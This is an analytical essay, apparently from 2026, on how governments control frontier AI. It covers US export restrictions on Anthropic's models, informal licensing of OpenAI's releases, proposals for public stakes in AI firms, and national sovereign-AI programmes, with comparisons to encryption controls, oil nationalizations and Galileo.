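The disagreement was therefore about whether the method gave attackers something they could not get elsewhere. Rozenshtein pointed out that no independent standard or process existed to answer this technical question. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). The quick reversal does not settle the matter, because Anthropic may have fixed a serious problem in 18 days, or the problem may have been less serious than officials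 first thought.

Others doubted that the weakness was the real reason. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* reports two competing explanations. Some believed that Anthropic had angered the White House by sharing a powerful model with a South Korean telecommunications company without permission, and others saw the order as a continuation of the Pentagon dispute. The administration's public attacks on Anthropic in February make the second explanation plausible but do not prove it.

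### Whether using a model counts as an export

The main legal objection was that nobody had exported anything. A person who uses Fable 5 sends a question over the internet and receives an answer, but not the model's weights or source code. The Commerce Department's authority over foreigners inside the United States depends on the idea of a "deemed export", which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner there as sending it to that person's home country. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department's rules suggest that using a model is not a release. The department decided in 2016 that potential access to a technology was not enough to count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls.

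The likely reply is that enough of a model's answers can give the technology away through distillation, which Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of using. The Harvard essay compares this to software. Engineers can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, but the department still does not count giving a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a model's answers a controlled release.

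Rozenshtein has suggested more narrowly that some individual answers might be controlled technology, for example if they helped someone build a restricted item. This would avoid the question of whether access is a release, because the user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick had restricted the models as a whole and identified no such answers.

The two provisions that Lutnick cited raised further problems. One concerns military-intelligence users linked to certain countries, including China and Russia, but his order also covered British and Japanese customers. The other lets agencies set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It fits better, but it still applies to exports, which leaves open whether using a model counts as an export. Software that its maker has already distributed widely may also be exempt.

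Even if these objections are right, they may not restrain the government much. Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the ordinary rules for challenging an agency in court. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, but the department lifted the controls a week later. Anthropic chose to negotiate and had its models back in 18 days, whereas its lawsuits against the Pentagon have lasted almost nine months. A company that loses money every day its product is offline has good reason to settle even if it thinks the order is unlawful.

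### GPT-5.6 and de facto licensing

OpenAI was the next company to change a release. On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly exempted Mythos 5, the company launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. It said officials had requested the limited launch. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone. Axios reported on 8 July that the Trump administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a wider launch, and the company released the model the next day.

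These events look like de facto licensing, in which no statute requires government approval but firms cannot in practice release a model without it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the order against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. The think tank, a frequent critic of Trump, accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. It objects to the secrecy, which would let a president favour an ally's company or demand political changes to a model without anyone knowing.

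According to Hogue-Spears, in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*, a White House official denied that any permission had been "required or granted". OpenAI's compliance with one request does not prove that a licensing system exists, and the company may have agreed with officials about the risk. But a developer that has just watched a competitor lose its best product in 90 minutes will find it hard to treat the next request as optional.

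The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore do not know which models the framework covers, what tests they must pass or what happens to a company that stays out.

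In June, Amodei called for binding tests before release and a government power to block unsafe models, along with protection against arbitrary use of that power. Days later, the Commerce Department used a similar power on his company. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to public disclosure, court review and a congressional override. This would keep much of the control that officials used in June but require them to explain their decisions.

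### China's control of its own developers

The Chinese government has controlled AI releases for longer, and with published rules. The 2023 rules that foreign chatbots must meet also apply to Chinese ones, though companies don't need approval to research a model or use it internally. Baidu released Ernie Bot 16 days after the rules took effect. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, more than 700 models had completed the approval process by the end of 2025, about twice as many as that spring.

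Chinese companies must also meet political requirements that American ones would refuse. Yet Hogue-Spears argues that China's system is easier to plan for, because a developer knows in advance what evidence it must submit. He expects Beijing to add tests of hacking ability and autonomy to the existing process rather than build a new one. Graylin and Rosenwasser take the number of approvals as evidence that review before release need not stop a fast-moving industry. That number does not include services that regulators rejected or companies never submitted.

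Beijing can also control what leaves the country. In August 2020 it added content-recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted exports, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok. In April 2026 its state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its completed purchase, for roughly $2 billion, of Manus, an AI start-up that was founded by Chinese engineers and had moved to Singapore. That summer the Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreigners' access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

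Like their American competitors, these companies are mostly privately owned, although the state holds small equity stakes in some of them. The greatest difference is that a Chinese developer could not realistically expect a ruling like Lin's. Beijing therefore has more complete control over companies it doesn't own, and can more easily direct them as well as stop them. For example, it discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying Nvidia's H200 chips to increase demand for less capable domestic ones.

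Open-weight models are the hardest part of this system to control, because no government can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Chinese developers have gained users around the world by publishing such models. Beijing would have to give up some of the influence this brings to control its best models as tightly as Washington briefly controlled Fable 5.

### What the encryption controls of the 1990s suggest

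The United States has tried before to restrict exports of software with civilian and military uses. In the early 1990s it classed strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them, as a munition. The NSA wanted to keep reading foreign communications. American companies could generally export only products with short keys, typically 40 bits long. Netscape therefore gave foreign customers a version of its web browser with weaker encryption than the American one.

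A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a message from the export version of Netscape in eight days, mostly with ordinary workstations. Each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities, so nobody could have tried them all for the 128-bit keys in the version Netscape sold in the United States.

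Strong encryption spread abroad despite US export rules. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991, and copies soon appeared on foreign computers. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in January 1996. Because the export rules did not cover printed books, his supporters published the source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned it into a computer in 1997. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

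The courts added to the pressure. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, sued for the right to publish an encryption program without a licence, and a federal appeals panel ruled in May 1999 that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment. The full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the Clinton administration dropped most of the restrictions on commercial encryption. American companies had complained for years that they were losing sales to foreign competitors.

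The export controls failed to keep strong encryption from foreigners who wanted it, but American companies obeyed them for most of a decade, and many foreigners used weak products because those came with their software. Whitfield Diffie and Susan Landau argued in *Privacy on the Line* (1998) that the rules also weakened security inside the United States, because companies preferred to make one version for everyone. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the old export-grade keys. The government kept its licensing power, and some encryption exports still require paperwork.

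Frontier AI is easier to control than encryption in one respect. One person could write an encryption program from published mathematics and run it on a home computer. A closed AI model needs a data centre and stays on its developer's servers. Commerce could cut off Fable 5 in an evening because foreign users had no copy of it. Even after a court victory for free speech, they would have regained access only if Anthropic chose to restore the service.

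Control over a closed model loses its value once someone else offers an equivalent. The day after the June order, Z.ai released an open-weight model and advertised that no government could withdraw it. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2 per cent of use in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of use among the top models in 2026. Most of that growth must have had other causes, such as low prices, and the figures exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. But the growth suggests that many customers would have an alternative if they lost access to a closed model.

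How long the control lasts therefore depends on how far behind the open models are. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that they were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, the ability that most worried officials in June. An American restriction on a new model might keep its hacking ability out of general circulation for about that long, which could be enough time to repair the most important software. The delay would be longer if Beijing also stopped Chinese developers from publishing their best models.

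## The view that governments will take ownership of AI firms

A government that licenses AI companies can stop them from selling a model, but it cannot easily make them build the models it wants, and their profits go to shareholders. Owning the companies could give it more control over what they build and a share of the profits. In 2026 a socialist senator, a Republican president and the chief executive of OpenAI all spoke in favour of public stakes in AI companies, though they disagreed widely about how much the public should own.

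### Four kinds of public ownership

A state nationalizes a private firm when it takes ownership of all or part of the firm or its assets. Full nationalization gives the government the most control, because a sole owner appoints the managers and can tell them what to do. Britain fully nationalized the Bank of England in 1946. Parliament gave the shareholders government bonds in exchange for their shares and gave the Treasury the power to direct the Bank.

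A minority stake gives the government part of the profits and, if the shares carry votes, a small say in who runs the company. A special voting share, or "golden share", usually pays nothing but lets its holder veto certain decisions. The Trump administration obtained one in June 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy US Steel. The president can now veto decisions such as moving the company's headquarters or shifting production abroad. That September, US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at an Illinois plant, reportedly after the Commerce Secretary threatened to use the veto.

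A public wealth fund holds investments on behalf of citizens. Alaska has put part of its oil income into one since the 1970s, and the fund paid each eligible resident $1,000 in 2025. Such funds usually own small stakes in many companies and don't run them, so they share out wealth without giving the state much power over business.

### The security case

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known security argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that the US government would start some kind of national AI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected AI far more capable than people to determine who wins wars, and he thought no start-up could protect it from Chinese spies. He also wanted a military chain of command, rather than a company's management, to make decisions about such systems. The journalist Spencer Ackerman reached a similar conclusion from the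 political left in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), where he called AI a weapon of mass destruction that the country cannot leave to oligarchs.

Aschenbrenner expected AI companies to work for the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or to merge their research teams more or less voluntarily. He did not think the government would necessarily buy them. The Manhattan Project was similar in that the government owned the factories that made plutonium and enriched uranium, and companies such as DuPont and Union Carbide ran them. Contractors still run 16 of the US Energy Department's 17 national laboratories. A government could therefore own a secure data centre and the models trained there while private companies still employed the engineers.

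The date Aschenbrenner predicted has not yet passed. He was right that Washington would intervene once models looked dangerous, but so far it has done so without taking ownership of AI firms. The risk of theft is a better argument for ownership than the risk of dangerous releases, because a government can block a release in 90 minutes but cannot recall a stolen model. Even so, defence companies already vet their staff and guard secrets under government rules while remaining private.

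### The case for sharing the gains

In June 2026, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, proposed a one-time 50 per cent tax that AI companies would pay in stock. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he justified the tax by arguing that the companies built their models from other people's writing, art and code. The government would put the shares into a wealth fund, and the fund's votes would give the public a say in how the companies develop AI.

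Sanders's U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would require companies to pay with new shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to issue another 100 to the Treasury. Someone who owned 10 per cent of the company would then own 5 per cent. The company would owe the public further shares whenever it issued more, including to its staff, so that the public's stake never fell below half.

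Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to create an AI sovereign wealth fund would tax companies with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI models, data centres, AI chips or advanced robots. A seven-member commission, with no more than four members from one party, would vote the public's shares and choose directors. The directors could put worker welfare, public safety or the environment ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. The fund could pay out 5 per cent of its value each year. A press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, gives its expected size as $7 trillion, so the annual payout could be $350 billion, or about $1,000 for every American.

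The American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, objects that the government would become half-owner of competing companies. US law generally bars one person from sitting on the boards of two competitors, because the companies might stop competing. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate companies, but all its directors would have the same goals, and shared goals would be hard to tell from coordination. Other critics told Columbia Gorge News that the tax would drive AI companies abroad.

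Roll Call (2026) considered the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and Sanders would then have to reintroduce it.

### The case for a rescue

Some supporters of nationalization would wait for the companies to fail. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders doubted that either company would ever make lasting profits. They pointed out that a frontier model is expensive to train and loses most of its value within months, when a better one appears, and that competitors give away models that are nearly as good.

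If investors gave up on the companies, Schneier and Sanders would split each one in two. The research teams would become national laboratories supervised by Congress, and public utilities would run the computers, much as some towns run their own electricity supply. Researchers would earn civil-service pay, and those who objected could leave. This is the weakest part of the plan, since the researchers are much of what the government would be paying for. Employing them through contractors, as the existing national laboratories do, would avoid the problem but cost taxpayers more.

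In recent decades, governments in rich countries have usually taken ownership of companies by rescuing them. In 2009 the US government put about $50 billion into General Motors and received 61 per cent of the company. It forced out the chief executive before it owned any shares, then mostly left the new managers alone. It sold its last shares in December 2013, at a total loss of about $11 billion. Britain rescued the Royal Bank of Scotland in 2008 and sold its last shares in May 2025. Neither government wanted to keep the company it rescued, whereas Schneier and Sanders want permanent public laboratories.

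So far investors have not rejected the AI companies. On 19 November 2026 Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest stock market debut ever, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). OpenAI is in a weaker position, with a projected loss of $14 billion for 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI has lowered the valuation it seeks from private investors to $1.25 trillion, but a company that can still hope for that much does not need a rescue.

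### Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic

The idea of smaller public stakes came partly from the industry. OpenAI's Sam Altman first suggested it to Trump in early 2025, according to *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026). On 5 June 2026, days after Senator Sanders announced his plan, Trump told reporters that the public might become a partner in the AI companies, which he said "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Many of Trump's supporters dislike the AI companies, and he hoped that sharing the profits would change their minds.

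In early July the Financial Times reported that Altman had proposed that each leading AI company give 5 per cent of its stock to a US public fund (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government…*). OpenAI had its own reasons to prefer this, since a 5 per cent gift would cost its shareholders far less than a 50 per cent tax, and a government that owned part of the company might be more reluctant to order a model offline.

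Anthropic has supported the general idea of a public fund, and the findings in Senator Sanders's bill cite its proposal, but it did not follow OpenAI's offer with one of its own. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported on 6 July that the company and the White House had not talked about a government stake. Anthropic later put about 5 per cent of its shares into its own Public Benefit Fund. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) reports that those shares carry no votes.

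Trump said no when TIME asked him on 28 September whether he would nationalize the leading AI laboratories. Asked why the government did not take shares in them instead, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that." *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reported the exchange on 1 October. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had announced a government stake by early December.

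### What 5 per cent and 50 per cent would buy

Anthropic now has a public share price, so it is the easiest company to use as an example. It ended its first day of trading worth about $1.75 trillion. To give the government a fraction f of a company with N shares by issuing new ones, the company must create

N × f / (1 − f)

shares. For every 100 existing shares, that means about 5.3 new ones for a 5 per cent stake and 100 for a 50 per cent stake. The payouts below use the 5 per cent yearly rate in Senator Sanders's bill and a US population of 340 million.

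| | 5 per cent stake | 50 per cent stake |
|---|---|---|
| Value | $87.5 billion | $875 billion |
| Yearly payout | $4.4 billion | $43.8 billion |
| Yearly payout per American | $13 | $129 |
| Votes on ordinary matters | a few per cent | half |

The small stake would bring little control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, explains that a company owned by its seven co-founders holds one special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes. The ordinary voting shares divide the other 49.9 per cent. A 5 per cent stake would therefore have about 2.5 per cent of the votes, or slightly more because partners such as Amazon and Google hold shares without votes. A separate trust elects most of the board. The filing warns buyers of ordinary shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

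Owning half of the company would be very different. The bill requires companies to give the Treasury new shares of every class, in proportion to those that already exist. Applied literally to Anthropic, it would create a second founders' share for the Treasury, and each founders' share would carry about 25 per cent of the votes. Half of the ordinary votes would bring the government's total to exactly 50 per cent. It could also deadlock the trust's choice of directors. The government could therefore block almost anything, but it would need someone else's support to make the company do anything new.

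A small stake might even weaken the government's control over AI. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes that a stake would give Washington a financial reason to help the companies grow. If the government owned 5 per cent of Anthropic and another order like the one in June 2026 cut the company's value by a tenth, the public's holding would fall by almost $9 billion. That loss would be small beside the damage from a serious cyberattack, but officials would know its size in advance and could only guess at the danger they hoped to prevent.

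### The arguments against ownership

David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, thinks the greater danger is a government that has too much control over AI. He compared government-owned AI with a central bank digital currency, which many American conservatives oppose because they fear it would let officials watch and block payments. He considers government-owned AI worse because it could also change what people read and believe. He accepted that Senator Sanders's idea was popular, and blamed its popularity on AI executives who had spent years talking about the technology's dangers.

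The Competitive Enterprise Institute, another free-market think tank, rejects even small government stakes in AI firms. It argues in *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* that "government participation in profits inevitably becomes government participation in direction". It worries that one government would be regulator, customer and shareholder at once. "Inevitably" is too strong, since Norway's government owns two-thirds of the oil company Equinor and has mostly let it operate as a business. But Norway has strong conventions against political interference in companies, and the Trump administration tried to ruin Anthropic's defence business over a contract clause even though it owned no stake in the company.

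The philosopher Nick Bostrom objects to nationalization for a different reason, which is that it would shut out most of the world. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he instead proposes that companies develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, and sell shares worldwide, including to foreign governments. The host government would still regulate safety but would promise not to seize the companies or force foreigners to sell their shares. Investors everywhere would then have a reason to defend the companies' property rights, and rival countries would have less reason to race against them.

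Bostrom calculates that a US government AI project would spread the gains less widely than even today's very unequal stock market. He uses the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone owns the same amount, to 1, when one person owns everything. Americans are about 4.2 per cent of the world's population, so if they owned the project equally and nobody else owned any of it, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that the coefficient for worldwide share ownership is about 0.90 to 0.92.

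The calculation is sounder for distributing money than for distributing power. Anyone with a brokerage account can now buy part of Anthropic, but the founders and the trust control it. Bostrom would prefer companies to distribute votes widely too, but the largest AI share sale so far did not do this. His plan also depends on a government keeping its promise when it most wants to break it. He therefore suggests placing data centres in several countries, so that those countries could seize them if the United States broke its promise.

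### What the oil takeovers suggest

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon used the term "obsolescing bargain" to explain why governments often break promises to foreign investors. Before a foreign company invests, it can go elsewhere, so the host government offers generous terms. Once the company has built wells and pipelines that it cannot move, the government can demand more.

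Suppose an oil company spends $1 billion on a field that earns $200 million a year and costs $50 million a year to run. Before investing, the company will insist on terms that let it recover the billion. Once it has spent the money, it does better by staying as long as it keeps anything more than its running costs, so the government could take almost $150 million a year without driving it out. The government also learns the business over time and may decide it no longer needs the company.

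In the 1970s oil-producing states went further and took the companies' assets. Iraq nationalized its main foreign-owned oil company in 1972. Saudi Arabia took 25 per cent of Aramco, the American consortium that produced its oil, in 1973. It raised its share to 60 per cent the next year and owned all of it by 1980. Venezuela nationalized its whole oil industry on 1 January 1976.

Iran nationalized its oil too early, in 1951. The British technicians left, British pressure kept most buyers away, and production fell by more than 90 per cent within two years. Governments that nationalized in the 1970s had more trained staff of their own and customers willing to defy the big companies. Saudi Arabia and Venezuela also kept paying the former owners for technical help.

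AI companies fit part of Vernon's pattern because data centres, like oil wells, cannot move. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing power at roughly $800 billion. Much of that will pay for buildings and chips that other companies own, so Amazon or Microsoft may resemble the oil companies more than Anthropic does.

An AI firm's staff are much harder to seize than its assets. Researchers who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman, but more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and he returned within five days. A government that took over a laboratory against its employees' wishes could own the company and still lose the people who make the next model, as Iran lost its British technicians when it nationalized its oil industry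 in 1951.

The model itself is a file, and a copy works as well as the original. A government that wanted to use it could demand a copy, so it would have less need to take over the whole business. But a stolen or seized model loses its value quickly, unlike an oilfield that produces for decades. Stephen Kobrin, a political scientist, found in 1987 that Vernon's bargain did not reliably shift in the host state's favour in manufacturing, where companies could protect their position by continually introducing new technology. Frontier AI changes much faster than most of the industries he studied.

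Staff mobility could matter less in future. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI improve itself. If that worked, a government that controlled the computers and the latest model would need far fewer people to continue the work. The company's bargaining power would then decline, much as Vernon described, and the government might find ownership most attractive when the technology was most dangerous.

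### What the Intel stake suggests

The US government bought its stake in the chipmaker Intel rather than seizing it. On 7 August 2025 Trump demanded that the company's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his past investments in China. The two met four days later. On 22 August Trump announced that Intel had agreed to give the government about 10 per cent of the company (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2025, *Trump says Intel agreed to give the government 10% of the chipmaker*). The government paid $8.9 billion, mostly from subsidies it had already awarded Intel but not yet handed over.

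Intel fits Vernon's theory because it had committed to building expensive American factories and needed the rest of the subsidy. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, but its stake rose greatly in value. Quartz (2026) reported in May that the stake was worth more than $50 billion, and Trump said he should have asked for more. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counts roughly 20 companies in which his administration has shares, rights to buy shares or golden shares.

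These deals needed the companies' agreement, at least formally. In April 1952 President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled within eight weeks that he had no authority to do so without approval from Congress. A president who tried to seize an AI company would probably face the same objection. Small voluntary stakes are therefore much more likely than nationalization, unless a company fails or a disaster persuades Congress to act.

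Governments outside the United States have less to take over. In September 2025 the Dutch government took powers to overrule the management of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which finished most of its chips, and European carmakers began to run short of them. The Dutch suspended their order on 19 November. A country that seized an American company's data centre could similarly end up with the chips but no access to the models that had run on them.

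Buying shares in a foreign AI firm does not guarantee a state access to its models. Sovereign wealth funds from Singapore and Qatar had already invested in Anthropic by June 2026, when a US order barred all foreign nationals from its best models. The funds kept their shares, but their countries' citizens lost access.

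## The view that countries will build their own AI

Because even a shareholder can lose access to a foreign company's models, many officials have concluded that a country can rely only on AI that it builds and runs itself. Days after the US order of June 2026, France and Germany argued at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, that Europe should start building sovereign AI now, according to Euronews' *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech* (2026). SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, wrote that it had built a government-backed model to "reduce reliance on foreign proprietary models". In October the trade body UKAI, which represents more than 270 British AI businesses, warned that Britain could become a "vassal state", according to Woollacott's *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans* (2026).

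A foreign government is most likely to cut off a service in an emergency, when the other country may need it most. Domestic capacity takes years to build, because power and cooling equipment for large data centres has long waiting times. A country that waits until it loses access will have no replacement ready. Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that most countries can build frontier AI, but they accept the argument's premise that "whoever produces the frontier controls the frontier".

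### Why Europe built Galileo

The best precedent is Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system. By the mid-1990s pilots, ship captains and farmers around the world relied on GPS, which was free and worked well, although the United States deliberately weakened the civilian signal, limiting its accuracy to about 100 metres. Günter Hein, an engineer who represented Germany in Galileo study groups, describes in *Inside Galileo* how Europe first developed EGNOS, a cheaper system that corrects GPS signals and warns of errors. But EGNOS was useless without GPS, and in 1999 the European Commission proposed an independent system.

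The United States objected to Galileo. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, wrote to European defence ministers that it could conflict with NATO's military systems (SpaceWar's *US Warns EU About Galileo's Possible Military Conflicts* (2001)). The Pentagon wanted to be able to jam other navigation signals in a war without disrupting its own, which it could not do if Galileo used the same frequencies as the American military signal. In March 2002 the State Department said it saw "no compelling need for Galileo", because GPS would meet everyone's needs (Times Higher Education's *'No need' for Galileo, says US* (2002)).

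The European Commission suspected that Washington was protecting a monopoly. In a January 2002 note reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Response to US action on frequencies to be used by Galileo* (2002), it warned that without Galileo Europe would "lose our autonomy in defence" within 20 to 30 years. It also said that an American company would sell the encryption chip for military receivers only as part of a complete receiver, at 10 to 50 times the price. The Pentagon replied that it could not intervene in industrial policy.

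EU transport ministers approved Galileo in March 2002, even though few people expected the United States to switch off GPS for Europe. CSIS, a Washington think tank, put the likelihood at nil. Many European armed forces saw little use for Galileo's encrypted service, because they already had agreements to use GPS. Hein thinks supporters exaggerated the economic benefits and had only two sound reasons: ending the American monopoly and gaining a place in an important industry.

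Europe paid heavily for its independence from GPS. Planners had estimated that the full Galileo system would start in 2008 and cost about €3.2 billion, much of it from private investors. The private financing collapsed in 2007, and governments had spent about €10 billion by the time Galileo began its first services in December 2016. Galileo may also have improved GPS. An American colleague told Hein that Galileo was the best investment in GPS, which had stagnated until it faced a competitor.

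The argument for independence is in one respect stronger for AI than for satellite navigation, since the United States has already cut its allies off from AI models. But a navigation satellite lasts a decade or more, and a receiver bought in 2016 still works. A frontier AI model falls behind its competitors within months, so a country that wanted to stay at the frontier would have to build a new model every year.

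### What it costs to keep up, and what it costs to lag

Woodward and Rogoyski use estimates from Epoch AI, which found that the chips and energy for a leading model's final training run have cost 2.4 times as much each year since 2016. Suppose that a leading run costs $1 billion today, and that a government sets aside exactly that amount every year. After t years, its budget would cover this share of a leading run:

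1 / 2.4ᵗ

After three years, the share would be about one fourteenth. To keep up, the government would have to spend $2.4 billion in the first year, $5.8 billion in the second and $13.8 billion in the third. If costs grew 3.5 times a year, as Epoch AI estimates they have since 2020, the share after three years would be only about one forty-third. Neither figure includes researchers' pay, which accounts for a quarter to a half of the cost of developing a model. Growth may be slowing because power and capital are running short, but costs would soon exceed a fixed budget even if they grew much more slowly.

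Better training methods also help countries that are willing to lag, because they halve the computing needed to reach a given level of ability about every eight months. In two years, reproducing today's best model would take about one eighth of the computing. The $1 billion training run would then cost about $125 million, or less if chips also became cheaper. A country that accepted a two-year lag could afford a model as capable as the world's best two years earlier.

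A country with a fixed budget of $1 billion would fall further behind the leaders each year. Better methods multiply what a dollar of computing can achieve by about 2.8 each year for everyone. The leaders also multiply their spending by 2.4 each year, so what they can achieve in training grows about 6.8 times a year. After three years, the country could do about 23 times as much with its $1 billion as at the start, but the leaders would have reached that point after about 1.6 years, leaving the country roughly 16 months behind. This assumes that the country learns every new method as soon as the leaders do, which is optimistic because leading companies keep many of their methods secret.

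A government could get a better model for free than it could train itself, since the best open-weight models are only about half a year behind the leading models in cybersecurity. A country therefore needs another reason to train a large model. It might want better performance in its own language, distrust models trained abroad, or fear that Chinese companies will stop publishing theirs.

Relying on older models is riskier in cyber defence than in translation or office work, because attackers may have newer ones. Woodward and Rogoyski call a national capability that lags behind "a floor, not parity".

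### Which parts a country can control

A country can control some parts of the AI supply chain without controlling them all. Chips are the hardest part to make at home. Japan is one of the few countries trying to catch up, and in April 2026 its government approved about $4 billion more for Rapidus, which aims to mass-produce leading-edge chips from 2027. But Rapidus relies on technology from the American company IBM and machines from the Dutch company ASML.

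Governments can buy data centres more easily, if they have the money and electricity. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts. A one-gigawatt data centre costs almost $40 billion, and its chips lose value quickly as better ones appear.

Training a model from scratch gives a country the most control over what the model learns. Most countries instead fine-tune an existing open-weight model, which means continuing its training on their own data. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost at a few million dollars per model.

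If a foreign supplier disappears, a country most needs the capacity for inference, or running a trained model. It could run open-weight models for its most sensitive government work for between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars. To have a fallback, it would need to buy the machines as well as download the model. Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 linked chips to run Kimi K3.

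Governing data and passing laws costs less but requires capable institutions. Singh and Sengupta distinguish data localisation, a legal requirement to store data inside the country, from data sovereignty, which means controlling who can use the data and the technology that holds it. A foreign company can still manage data stored inside the country. A government also needs the legal power to audit AI systems and the staff to do so. Singh and Sengupta warn that control can fade after a model's release, because each update or connection to an outside service may introduce a new foreign dependence.

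### What national programmes have delivered

National programmes differ greatly in size, but all those below depend on American chips. The figures include both announced plans and money governments have already spent.

| | Money | Computing capacity | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | €200 billion target, public and private | Four or five "gigafactories" planned, each with about 100,000 chips | None yet from these sites |
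| Saudi Arabia | More than $100 billion planned | 2,200 megawatts planned | Arabic models |
| India | About $1.1 billion for the IndiaAI Mission | About 38,000 chips, which the government rents out cheaply | Sarvam and Param2, for Indian languages |
| Japan | At least ¥10 trillion (about $65 billion) for chips and AI by 2030 | National systems including ABCI 3.0, with about 6,000 chips | Japanese versions of Meta's Llama, among others |
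| South Korea | About ₩530 billion ($390 million) for national models | More than 260,000 chips on order for government and industry | A.X K1, among others |
| United Kingdom | £2 billion for public computing | 21 exaFLOPS, or 21 billion billion calculations a second | National model due in late 2026 |

The EU's plan is large for a public project but small compared with those of American companies. Its five gigafactories would have about 500,000 chips in total, fewer than the roughly 550,000 at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 site alone. European industry also pays roughly twice as much for electricity as American industry, which makes training AI models more expensive. The EU's technology package of June 2026 may speed up construction, but it will not replace the imported chips.

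Saudi Arabia has given the job of building its AI to HUMAIN, a state-backed company. By Woodward and Rogoyski's power estimates, HUMAIN's planned 2,200 megawatts could power between 1.2 million and 1.7 million chips. HUMAIN needs American permission to import them, and in November 2025 the US government authorised up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips for the company.

India has concentrated on using AI in public services rather than competing at the frontier. Singh and Sengupta apply their model of sovereignty to India and think the country risks buying computing power and building models without securing lasting control. It still lacks a coordinated system for updating models, correcting their biases and monitoring them after release.

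South Korea's A.X K1 shows how cheaply a country can train a respectable model. According to CNAS, a group led by SK Telecom trained it from scratch on 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia chips for about 73 days and released it with open weights under a government programme. That is at most 2.7 million chip-hours, which would cost $5 million to $8 million to rent at $2 to $3 an hour. The estimate leaves out staff, data and failed experiments, but it is still far below the cost of a frontier model. The government has also been strict about what counts as a Korean model. In January 2026 it dropped a team led by the internet company Naver from the programme, partly because the team's model reused a component from Alibaba's Qwen.

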